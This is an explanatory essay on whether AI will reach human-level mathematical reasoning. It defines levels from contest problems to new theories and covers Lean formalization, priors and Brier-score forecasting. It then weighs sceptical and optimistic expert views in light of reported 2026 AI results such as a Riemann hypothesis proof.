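# Will AI reach human-level mathematical reasoning? The experts' disagreement and what it shows about forecasting in mathematics

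## What is meant by human-level mathematical reasoning, and by a forecast of it

Human-level mathematical reasoning, the ability to do mathematics as well as people do, is a goal of artificial intelligence (AI) research. The mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, traces the effort back to 1956, when Newell, Simon and Shaw devised a program that proved some early theorems of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Mathematicians have long disagreed about how far such machines can go. Some hold that a program lacks the judgement a researcher gains from years of failed attempts. Others see no barrier, and still others think that proving theorems was never the right measure. The dispute sharpened in 2026, when AI systems settled several famous questions, among them the Riemann hypothesis, for which a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a machine-checked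 proof on 20 November. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things, so this section starts by defining the terms.

### Conjectures, proofs and the rest of the job

A proof is an argument that derives a statement from axioms (agreed starting assumptions) and earlier results, with every step following by logic. Mathematicians call a proved statement a theorem. A conjecture is a statement that they suspect is true but cannot yet prove. One counterexample disproves a conjecture, however much evidence supports it. An open problem is a precisely stated question with no accepted proof or disproof.

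In the 1790s the teenage Gauss looked at tables of prime numbers and guessed that the number of primes up to *x* is roughly *x*/log *x*. Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin proved him right in 1896. What happened in between was partly a matter of definitions. Riemann introduced the complex zeta function, a formula that ties the primes to the geometry of complex numbers, and number theorists credit that step with making the proof possible. The logician Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, uses the episode to argue that writing down a definition can itself be a substantial achievement. (The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about this same function: that certain points where it equals zero all lie on one line.)

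Besides proving theorems, a research mathematician chooses which problems deserve years of work, guesses what is true, makes definitions, and explains results to other people. The work of finding a good set-up is easy to overlook afterwards, because the set-up makes the theorem look trivial. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) describes his own second-best theorem as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right, and the preliminaries as easier still.

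Explanation is the hardest of these to pin down, and Avigad has a small example that helps. Take two numbers that are each a sum of two squares, such as 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares (7² + 4²), and this always happens. One proof multiplies everything out and rearranges:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone who knows school algebra can check that, but the fact still looks like a coincidence. Another proof treats a² + b² as the "norm" of the complex number a + bi and uses the rule that the norm of a product equals the product of the norms. The theorem then follows in one line. Both proofs establish the theorem with equal certainty, but the second also explains why it is true, and its method of extending the number system and then studying its symmetries is now used throughout number theory.

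### Five levels

"Human-level" could refer to any of these tasks, and people rarely say which. Five levels cover most of what they mean.

1. Contest problems. These have known answers, and a gifted student can solve them in hours. The standard example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for school students, where He reports that systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024 (a silver medal) and 35 in 2025 (gold).

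2. Set research questions. Here the person asking already has the answer, but finding it takes specialist knowledge. In May 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI brought thirty researchers to Berkeley, He among them, to write such questions for the top tier of its FrontierMath benchmark. They aimed at the sort of problem one might hand to an advanced postdoc. Every answer had to be a single exact number, so that nobody would need to read a proof to mark it.

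3. Publishable results. These are new, and a journal would take them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* tells how Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT in October 2025 on a question dating from 1983: whether a widely used method for finding the lowest point of a function, due to Yurii Nesterov, always settles there or might oscillate forever. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs with useful pieces in them. Ryu kept the good pieces and fed them back, and had a simplified case after about twelve hours of work and the full result some days later. He thought a top optimization journal would have published it without the AI component.

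4. Famous open problems. Many experts have tried these and failed, usually for decades. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, a question about when one polynomial map can undo another.

5. New theories. Nobody has posed a question yet, and the achievement is a set of concepts that reorganises a field. The nineteenth-century axioms for groups are a good human example, since they brought together cases from the theory of equations, number theory and geometry that had looked separate.

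The boundaries are not always clear. Epoch AI has since collected 49 open problems, most of which fall between a publishable result and a famous open problem. Their proposers and referees graded them by importance, and by autumn 2026 He counted ten as solved: 6 of 22 "moderately interesting" ones, 2 of 18 "solid results", 1 of 6 "major advances" and 1 of 3 "breakthroughs". AI alone solved five of the ten, and people working with AI solved the other five.

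It is easy to slide from one level to another without noticing. From scores of about 90% on the top tier of FrontierMath, He concludes that AI can solve the generic well-defined research problem 90% of the time. But the benchmark consists of set questions with numerical answers, and on Epoch AI's open problems the success rate in the same lecture is about 20%. (That lower figure is not a fair measure of everyday research either, because the proposers picked problems that had already resisted people.)

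Two experts can also seem to contradict each other when they have different levels in mind. Richard Borcherds, a Fields Medal winner, admits that AI is already better than him at almost everything he does, according to Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, written by a mathematician of 45 years, argues that current AI by itself would most likely not have come up with compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI scanner build its image from far fewer scans. Inventing it required asking the right questions, which the mathematician doubts current models would have known how to do. One person could hold both opinions, since mathematicians spend most of their time on work other than founding new fields.

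Other disagreements remain after this clarification and are much harder to reconcile. In the same Quanta article, from April 2026, Igor Pak of UCLA doubted that AI could make any progress on certain great problems of number theory, which he expected to stay open for centuries. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said he would be shocked if, within twenty years, AI were not producing mathematics that was better in many measurable ways than any human mathematician's.

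### Language models, reinforcement learning and Lean

Most of the systems in question are built around a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. Engineers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. It then writes by picking one fragment after another, a procedure that doesn't guarantee the result is true. In He's example, a few years ago ChatGPT would in effect have guessed the seventh digit of 23/145, with a one-in-ten chance of being right, whereas a current system hands the calculation to a program that can do arithmetic.

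Reinforcement learning is a further stage of training, in which a model makes attempts and an algorithm adjusts it towards the ones that earn a reward. If the model tries to prove a theorem a hundred times and three attempts pass a check, the algorithm makes the steps in those three more likely next time. In mathematics a computer can often check the attempts, either by comparing a number with the known answer or by checking a proof line by line, whereas in most subjects a person has to judge them, which is slow and unreliable.

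Software called a proof assistant does the line-by-line check, verifying every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013. Rewriting ordinary mathematics so that Lean can check it is called formalization, and it would be impractical without a library of earlier results to build on. Mitchell Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Lean's shared library, Mathlib, as his main reason for using Lean. A small piece of code called the kernel does the checking. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

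A proof that passes the checker shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the formal statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement because it is grammatical. This mistake is harmless because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made the statement easier than the real theorem would be much worse, because a proof of it might well pass.

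Mismatches do occur. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that for around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. A critic argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's Lean-checked result in quantum field theory establishes a weak form of existence that the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes.

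The Riemann hypothesis was a better case because number theorists had agreed on the formal statement beforehand. Loeffler and Stoll published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before there was any proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the new code is exactly Mathlib's version, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

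Lean may also verify a proof that nobody understands. This was rarely a problem for most of history, because the only way to check a proof was to follow it. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whose blog the Hindustan Times quoted after the Riemann announcement, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

### Priors and tacit knowledge

A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim, or to the success of a method, before working on it. Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change that probability.

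Say a mathematician gives a method a 20% chance of proving her conjecture. She tries it on an easier special case. If the method is going to work in general, she thinks, it will handle the special case 90% of the time; if it is doomed, it will still handle the special case 30% of the time. It succeeds. Her new probability is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

A colleague who sees the same success but started at 2% ends up at about 6%. The first researcher will probably spend another month on the method and the colleague will drop it, so a good deal of research skill lies in having decent priors.

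Mathematicians often cannot say where their priors come from. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of skill tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can recognise a familiar face among thousands but cannot explain how. Similarly, an experienced number theorist may abandon an approach after half a page without being able to explain why. Polanyi's remark is about what people can put into words. Whether a machine could learn the same skill without anyone putting it into words is a separate, contested question.

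### What makes a forecast scoreable

A forecast assigns a probability to an event, and it needs a date and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. "AI will reach human-level mathematics by 2030" has a date but no rule. Even a more specific forecast, such as "AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026", needs a rule for what counts as a solution. These problems are the seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Riemann proof makes the forecast correct if a proof that passes Lean is enough, but the forecast is wrong if the Institute has to recognise the solution. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* explains that the Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

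Forecasts often start from the base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in similar past cases. Christina Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that by the start of 2026 only one of the seven prize problems had been solved, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2003. That is one solution in roughly 160 problem-years, or about 0.6% per problem per year, which implies a chance of about 4% that at least one of the remaining six would be solved in any given year. This was a reasonable prior for 2026 for someone who expected the year to resemble the previous twenty-five, but a base rate can't be used to judge whether that expectation is sound.

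Once the outcome is known, one can score the forecast. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecast of 10% scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and a forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happened.

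A single score proves little, so forecasters average over many questions. If one of ten events happens, a person who gave each a 10% chance has one bad score of 0.81 and nine of 0.01, for an average of 0.09. A person who gave each a 60% chance averages 0.34, despite having the better forecast for the one event that happened, which is the one people remember. Forecasts about AI and mathematics are hard to judge by averaging because there are few of them and they tend to succeed or fail together.

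### Where machines stood in early December 2026

By early December 2026 machines had clearly reached the level of contest problems and set research questions, and the best public models scored 90% or slightly higher on FrontierMath's top tier. They were also producing publishable results in bulk, although OpenAI had retracted three of its 722 papers over a sign error and outside checking of the rest was unfinished. On famous open problems, the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the Riemann proof on 21 November, and a claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, another prize problem, had appeared the day before. People mostly dispute how much of the credit for such results belongs to the machine, since a mathematician, Levent Alpöge, chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the early work. Whether AI can create new theories is the least settled question. Shortly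 before the Riemann announcement, Yang-Hui He judged that no major conjecture raised by AI had yet passed what he and his colleagues call the Birch Test. To pass, a conjecture must be produced by a machine without human steering, be concrete enough to state, and be interesting enough for mathematicians to take up. Some of He's colleagues think AI will never create a new field, but he sees no reason why it should not.

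## The view that machines lack the judgement that experience gives

In 1939 Alan Turing described mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. Roughly, intuition is seeing that something is true without consciously working it out, and ingenuity is arranging the steps that prove it. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026), which cites the passage, takes programs that learn to find proofs as a sign that machines can learn part of intuition, but leaves open whether they can learn all of it. Mathematicians who doubt that AI will reach the upper levels of research often think that the rest of intuition is the important part, and that people acquire it only through years of failed attempts.

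### The argument and its arithmetic

In its strongest form the argument goes like this:

1. A hard proof takes many steps, with many options at each, so nobody can try every path.
2. Mathematicians find proofs anyway, after trying very few paths. They can do this only because they have good priors about which statements are true and which methods will work.
3. These priors come from their own failed attempts, from people who correct them, and from conversation.
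4. Published papers contain the finished proof and almost nothing of what came before it.
5. A system trained on papers therefore lacks the priors, and will fail on any problem too large to search without them.

The first two steps are easy to make precise. Suppose a proof takes 15 steps, each step offers 20 options, and only one sequence of choices works. A prior that always keeps the right option among the best few shrinks the search enormously:

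| Options kept at each step | Paths to try | Time at a million paths per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (no prior) | 20¹⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | about a million years |
| 4 | 4¹⁵ ≈ 1.07 × 10⁹ | 18 minutes |
| 2 | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 | 0.03 seconds |

This simplifies real proofs, in which the number of options varies and a theorem usually has more than one proof, but the number of possibilities still grows very fast.

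Trying 32,768 paths at a day each would still take a person about ninety years, so mathematicians must do more than rank their options well. They also notice early when they have gone wrong. Someone who keeps two options at each of the 15 steps, and recognises a bad one as soon as she tries it, has to try at most 2 × 15 = 30 options. If she could not rank the 20 options at each step but still recognised every bad one immediately, she would have to try at most 300.

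The quality of the prior also matters a great deal. If it ranks the right option in the top two only 90% of the time, the chance that it does so at all 15 steps is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. A slightly worse prior will therefore miss most proofs of this length.

Strong priors can also lead mathematicians to leave the same path unexplored. Paul Erdős's unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), most mathematicians expected a known, elegant arrangement to be about the best possible, so they generally tried to prove that it was. In May 2026 an OpenAI model used ideas from algebraic number theory to show that it was not. In the essay's view, an expert in that field who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but no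 such expert had a reason to look.

The third step of the argument is about how failure produces good priors. In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, Asvin G. (2025) describes a mathematician as having different degrees of confidence in connected statements and updating them after each attempt, roughly by Bayes' rule. She also learns from failed attempts, but how much she learns from one depends on the terms in which she describes it.

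His example is the Königsberg puzzle, where people wanted to know whether a walk could cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Each failed attempt ruled out one route but gave them almost no information about the others. Euler looked for what the failures had in common. A walker who enters a piece of land has to leave it, so every piece except the first and the last needs an even number of bridges. In Königsberg all four pieces had an odd number, so no such walk exists.

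This example supports the argument better than the arithmetic does. Better priors about routes could not have settled the question, because no route works. Euler needed a new concept, the number of bridges at each piece of land, and he found it by working on the problem. Asvin G. thinks current systems cannot do this, because a language model's concepts stay fixed while it works on any one problem. That seems too strong. The numbers a model learned in training do stay fixed, but it can write down a new definition partway through its working and use it from then on, as a person does on paper. It may not find a good definition, however.

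People who accept the argument disagree about exactly what machines lack, which matters because engineers could supply some of the things they propose.

### Missing data

When OpenAI's o1 model was new, Epoch AI interviewed four mathematicians, including Terence Tao and the olympiad expert Evan Chen, about automating their work. Chen said that specialised areas often lack training material, and Tao added that for many research topics "you're talking a dozen papers", which is very little for a language model to learn from. The papers are also a biased sample because mathematicians, as one participant said, "only publish our best proofs of our best theorems". Graduate students spend years trying bad ideas and learning from someone else why they are bad, but hardly any of this is published.

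De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe published proofs as full of gaps and tacit assumptions that readers fill in from the mathematical community's background understanding.

If missing data were the only problem, models would do well in fields where many mathematicians work and badly in fields where few do. They would also improve once someone recorded mathematicians at work. The interviewees suggested observing people as they correct their mistakes and tackle new problems alongside an AI system, and using proof checkers to generate large numbers of artificial examples. Ernest Ryu spent twelve hours sorting ChatGPT's good fragments from its bad ones, which must have left a transcript of the kind that papers omit.

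But a newcomer to a field with a dozen papers has only the same dozen to read, and some newcomers still become experts. A shortage of papers therefore cannot be what separates them from the machine.

### Missing feedback

The newcomer does have practice, with correction. Tao's complaint in the Epoch AI interviews was mainly about learning from correction. He said that models of the time could propose plausible strategies for a hard problem, but were very bad at working out what a failed strategy meant for the next attempt.

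In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, Tao calls the missing skill a mathematical "sense of smell", the feeling that something in an argument is off before one has found the error. AI-produced proofs often looked flawless, but contained subtle errors that, once found, were stupid ones no human would have made. The systems also had trouble detecting when they had taken a wrong turn. In the arithmetic above, that ability reduces the search from 32,768 paths to 30 steps.

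Those remarks concern earlier models, and Tao thought machines could have a sense of smell too. He said that AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, has one. It can recognize that a position is good for White without being able to explain why, and that is enough for it to plan. An AI with the same sense for proofs could propose splitting a problem into two parts and judge that both looked easier than the original and were still likely to be true. Tao said it was unclear how to give AI this sense in mathematics.

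Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner whom Epoch AI also interviewed, describes a similar skill as a "nose", though he is not sceptical of the technology in general. In May 2026 he reported, in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, that the model had produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him. By August OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems, and Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, tried to work out what LLMs still lacked.

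When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it often offered approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. Its answers would also end with the claim that his question had been reduced to a narrower and more precise one. He writes that this is encouraging the first time, but much less so after five times without obvious progress. He suspects that the models succeed by trying many ideas, most of them not especially novel, until one works. He found some support for this in experts' reactions to the new proofs. Several were amazed at first, but decided on closer inspection that a suitable specialist with the right small hint could have found the argument quite easily.

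Gowers sees two reasons why machines might not develop this judgement on their own. The training texts are mostly tidied proofs that hide how their discoverers thought. And a system with huge knowledge and speed is under little pressure to prune its search, because it can succeed despite the wasted effort. The table shows how weak judgement could go unnoticed. A machine that keeps four options at each of 15 steps finishes in 18 minutes. At 30 steps the same machine needs about 36,000 years, whereas one that keeps two options needs 18 minutes. If Gowers is right, weak judgement would become visible only on problems with deep enough search trees.

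If this diagnosis is right, models will keep producing plausible openings and handling their own failures badly, and they will improve when training rewards handling failure well. Gowers proposes, for example, penalising a system for exploring too many dead ends or for copying the answer from the literature. He does not rule out that ordinary training will produce this judgement within a year or two, and he expects models to overcome the problem fairly soon. Press summaries tended to make his view sound more definite. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out that one outlet had summarised the post as top mathematicians calling the models poor creative thinkers.

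Gowers also says that a machine proof would change his mind if it surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. That problem concerns how large a collection of points can be if no three of them lie on a line, in a space with many dimensions but only three positions along each. The new bound was much stronger than earlier ones, and the method was unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying. However, a surprising idea in a machine proof may already be in the training data, in which case an earlier mathematician did the deep thinking. He suggests testing weaker models, partly shielded from the literature, on problems designed for the purpose, though he admits this would not be easy.

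### Missing body and imagination

The repairs above would not satisfy Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician known for his work on the stability of black holes. He wrote *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) in October, after OpenAI released 722 papers and before the Riemann proof. He accepts that many of the new results are correct and that machines will increasingly outperform people at tasks we have treated as measures of intelligence. But he claims that none of this shows that machines can invent new concepts and theories, and that human invention draws on things a machine does not have.

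One of these is thought that comes before words. Einstein told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking. He worked with images and looked for words later. Klainerman infers that a text records an idea only after somebody has found words for it, so a machine has access to the finished work but not to the act of imagination behind it. On this account, a fuller archive of notes and failed drafts would not help much, because the notes would also be words.

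Klainerman also argues that the body shapes human thought through hunger, pain, fear and desire, and that cameras and mechanical limbs do not give a machine any of these. He adds taste, faith, moral sense and competitiveness to the list of what machines lack, calling them attributes "whose workings do not appear to be reducible to algorithms". His argument reflects his philosophical views. He doubts that physical processes in the brain fully explain the mind, and he holds that mathematical objects belong to a reality beyond the physical world which the mind can explore. A reader who rejects these views can still accept much of the rest of the essay, but will have less reason to see the limit on machines as permanent.

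His more mathematical argument starts from two nineteenth-century results. The quadratic formula solves any equation of degree two using arithmetic and a square root, and similar formulas with higher roots exist for degrees three and four. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such general formula exists for degree five or above. Évariste Galois then associated each equation with the group of symmetries of its solutions, and showed that the structure of this group determines whether such a formula exists. His theory explains why the general formulas stop at degree four, and also covers individual equations, some of which can be solved this way even at degree five. Klainerman says mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. On this view, AI's results so far, however hard, would be achievements like Abel's.

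Klainerman thinks famous problems make AI look more capable than it is, for a related reason. Somebody has already formulated the question and developed the relevant concepts, and many methods are available to combine. Mathematics keeps acquiring new concepts and whole new fields, often through contact with physics, so it looks like a closed system only if its purpose is to settle such problems. His example of a badly chosen target is OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which relies on a specially designed external force acting on the fluid. The prize rules allow this, but he thinks the solution teaches little about real fluids. Before computers could help, he would have considered it "professional malpractice" to encourage somebody to construct the solution by hand. He considers the foundational question to be whether solutions stay well behaved for all time outside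 some exceptional set of starting conditions, and he thinks it is far beyond both people and AI at present.

Finally, he questions whether training can lead a model to major discoveries. Engineers train a model by reducing a loss function, a number that measures how far its output is from what they want. They can define one for predicting the next word or proving a stated theorem, but he asks "What is the loss function" for discovering calculus, genetics or quantum mechanics. Small improvements to Newtonian mechanics do not obviously lead to general relativity, so a procedure that works by small improvements may never produce such a theory. He thinks those who predict that it will should explain how.

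The inference from Abel and Galois is sound but limited. Solving a stated problem doesn't demonstrate the ability to found a theory, but it doesn't demonstrate the lack of that ability either. The argument also holds machines to the fifth of the levels distinguished earlier, which most professional mathematicians never reach.

Einstein's letter to Hadamard does not fully support Klainerman's argument. The letter suggests that words are a poor record of thought, but it does not follow that a machine which learns from words must also think in them. Between receiving text and producing it, a language model does arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which are no more verbal than Einstein's images. The essay also gives no example of a definition or proof that depended on bodily experience such as hunger or fear, so it is hard to say which mathematical task a system without a body should fail.

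His best argument is the question about the loss function, but Galois had no loss function to follow either, at least none that anyone has written down. Asvin G. suggests, as one direction for AI research, designing new axioms and judging them by how much mathematics they open up, but concedes that this programme has no working algorithm. The practical obstacle is that a training process that relied on other mathematicians' verdict would have to wait a long time for it. Galois died in 1832, and his main paper appeared in print only in 1846.

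Schneier on Security shares Klainerman's reading of the evidence but not his forecast. It reports no case of an AI developing a substantial new conceptual framework by August 2026, but expresses confidence that one eventually will and guesses that this will happen sooner rather than later.

The Riemann proof is the obvious test of Klainerman's claim. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Tao as saying in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems because they are "pretty sure" a solution requires either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. A new type of mathematics would count against Klainerman, but a new connection could still be a recombination of existing ideas. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar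 ideas in OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement, but at first glance thought the full proof completely different. The full proof is 17 million lines of code, so a first glance cannot establish whether the difference amounts to a new concept.

### Does lacking the record mean lacking the skill?

The weakest step in the original argument is the last, which infers what a machine lacks from what papers omit. Gowers himself notes that human mathematicians don't learn much about how to do research from reading about other people's experience either. They see the same tidied proofs and learn the rest by doing mathematics. If the omission of failed attempts from papers were enough to stop a machine from developing judgement, it would stop students too.

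A learner can also infer things that its sources never state. In a comment under Peter Woit's blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, from around 2022, Eric Lehman describes a small language model trained on true sentences about geography, such as "California is west of Nevada". The model ends up with a kind of map in its internal numbers, though nobody showed it one, because a map is an efficient way to get the sentences right. A model trained on enough proofs might similarly acquire some of the habits that produced them. It is unclear how much it could recover, because a proof reveals less about the failed attempts behind it than the geography sentences reveal about the map.

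A machine can also gain experience of its own. AlphaZero learned Go without an archive of grandmasters' mistakes. Another commenter on Woit's post observes that in a few hours it played roughly as many games as elite players have played and studied in the history of Go, and went down many of the same dead ends. Klainerman acknowledges in a note that some systems now train on feedback from their own attempts at problems, which means that step 5 no longer describes them. Experiments will have to show whether practice on checked proofs gives the same judgement in mathematics that self-play gives in Go. Go is the easier case because its rules and vocabulary never change.

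Ironically, AlphaZero's skill is itself tacit knowledge. Asvin G. describes reinforcement learning as the discipline of learning implicitly. He thinks machines lack the opposite ability, which is to turn a pattern they have picked up into a named definition that others can use. He and Klainerman both expect machines to have trouble with new concepts, but for nearly opposite reasons.

Levent Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof gives some direct evidence about judgement, because he describes who decided what. The proof derives from Stepanov's argument for an easier relative of the hypothesis. That argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, but multiplicity is hard to find among the whole numbers. Alpöge had guided the work towards a simplified setting, which led to the idea of imitating multiplicity with a chain of constructions called theta lifts.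 In the letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge reports that Claude suggested making the chain √*X* long for a sum of length *X*, and that there were tens of contributions like it.

Choosing that length looks very much like the kind of judgement that a machine trained on papers was supposed to lack. But the evidence is one participant's account, which does not show how many other lengths Claude had considered. Claude could have reached the same suggestion through a wasteful search instead of good judgement.

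Mathematicians use "judgement" to mean deciding which results matter, as well as choosing a route to a proof. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* defines mathematical judgement as telling a correct but boring result from one that could change how people think about a whole area. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which reports using AI to find proofs in a branch of analysis, lists deciding which proof strategies deserve more work and which theorems matter among the tasks likely to become more central for people.

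A mistake in choosing a route to a proof usually shows up sooner than a mistake in choosing which theorem to prove. Software can detect that a bad route has failed to produce a proof, but a proof checker accepts boring and important theorems alike. Peter Shor, commenting on Woit's post, could think of almost no sure sign that a line of research had been worthwhile, except that it later turned out to be the right tool somewhere else. That can take decades to emerge, whether people or machines did the research. Lehman thought machines might have the advantage here, since a system familiar with everything that proved useful in the past may be better at guessing what will be useful next.

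A third commenter, then working at OpenAI, joked that once machines could tackle any problem as well as an olympiad gold medallist, mathematicians would retreat to saying that the machines still lacked the taste of John von Neumann and his friends. Mathematicians have since done more or less that. Their claim could still be true, but the retreat makes it important to test it, and there is no test yet for taste in conjectures and definitions. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a project that sets AI systems unpublished research problems, counts finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks as at least as important as proving things, but its organisers say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure that ability.

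## The view that no part of mathematics is closed to machines

Many mathematicians who are unimpressed by current systems still think machines could eventually do everything a mathematician does. When OpenAI's o1 model was new, all four people Epoch AI interviewed (Tao, Gowers, Borcherds and Chen) agreed that machines could in principle discover and prove new theorems without human oversight. A more confident group expects machines to overtake people at all of mathematics, including developing new theories, within a few years. Most of the usual arguments support only the weaker claim, that machines could eventually do all of mathematics. The stronger claim needs different evidence, since someone who sees no barrier could still expect the remaining progress to take a century.

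### The chess players who expected a wall

Borcherds based his view partly on chess. Twenty or thirty years earlier, he had talked to a few very strong players, who told him that computers would never understand certain things about the game and would soon stop improving. The computers kept getting better. He therefore gave little weight to mathematicians' claims that AI will never do certain things because it doesn't really understand.

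This is a decent argument about that kind of prediction. The players knew a lot about chess, but they couldn't tell from that what a program needs to win. Nobody could work out from "never understand" which games the computer would lose, either. Programs later beat world champions without anybody settling whether they understood anything. Mathematicians who say that machines lack understanding have the same problem, unless they can name a task that machines will fail.

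But this is one example, and Borcherds chose it knowing how it had turned out. The history of machine mathematics went differently. The philosophers Dean and Naibo, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, quote the Lighthill Report, a 1973 British review of AI, which found that the early hopes for theorem-proving programs had largely gone unmet because the number of combinations to search grew faster than computers improved. Someone who doubted those programs in 1960 would have seemed right for decades.

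Mathematics also differs from chess in ways that matter to a machine. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) cites the number theorist Peter Sarnak, a former semiprofessional chess player, who notes that chess is finite and has artificial rules, whereas arithmetic is infinite. A typical chess position allows a few dozen legal moves, but the next step in a proof can introduce something the theorem's statement never mentions, as the shorter proof about sums of two squares did with complex numbers. The rules of chess also define who has won, so a program can play against itself and learn from the result. A program trying to prove a stated theorem has a goal nearly as definite as checkmate, but one trying to create a new field doesn't. The analogy with chess is therefore fairly good for contest problems, set research questions and famous open problems, but poor for new theories.

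Some machine proofs resemble the play of strong chess computers. In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve a 1966 Erdős problem about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that earlier attempts began by translating the problem into the language of probability, whereas ChatGPT left it in its original terms. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford compared this to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention".

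Sarnak has proposed an AlphaZero Test for the part of mathematics he thinks is unlike chess. A program receives no outside data or theory, only the Ramanujan conjecture as Ramanujan stated it, and must determine whether the conjecture is true. The conjecture limits the size of the numbers in a certain sequence. Pierre Deligne proved it in the 1970s, using a large body of algebraic geometry that others had helped to build. Sarnak expects the program to fail on this conjecture and on most other theorems whose proofs depend on a developed theory. Gamburd adds that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would not count as a pass, because the system started from mathematicians' existing work on the problem.

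Sarnak may well be right, but no person could pass this test either. Ramanujan didn't prove his own conjecture, and mathematicians needed almost sixty years to prove it. It would be extraordinary if a program passed, but a failure would be little evidence that machines are below the human level.

### What Gödel, Church and Turing proved

Sarnak also mentions that arithmetic is undecidable, which many people take as proof that machines can't do all of mathematics. Dean and Naibo defend a careful version of this objection. They argue that finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and that we can measure its difficulty by how hard it is to decide whether any given statement follows from the axioms. For most interesting axioms, that general problem is either unsolvable or would take any computer far too long to solve. They conclude that important open questions will stay hard to settle,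 whatever happens in AI.

The argument rests on three results:

- Gödel (1931): take any consistent axioms that a program can list and that cover addition and multiplication of whole numbers. There is a statement about whole numbers that these axioms neither prove nor disprove.
- Church and Turing (1936): no program can take an arbitrary statement and always answer correctly whether it follows from the axioms. In 1921 the logician Heinrich Behmann had compared such a procedure to the philosopher's stone, and said it would turn mathematics into "one enormous triviality".
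- Fischer and Rabin (1974): for whole numbers with addition alone, a correct procedure does exist, but every such procedure takes impractically long on some fairly short statements.

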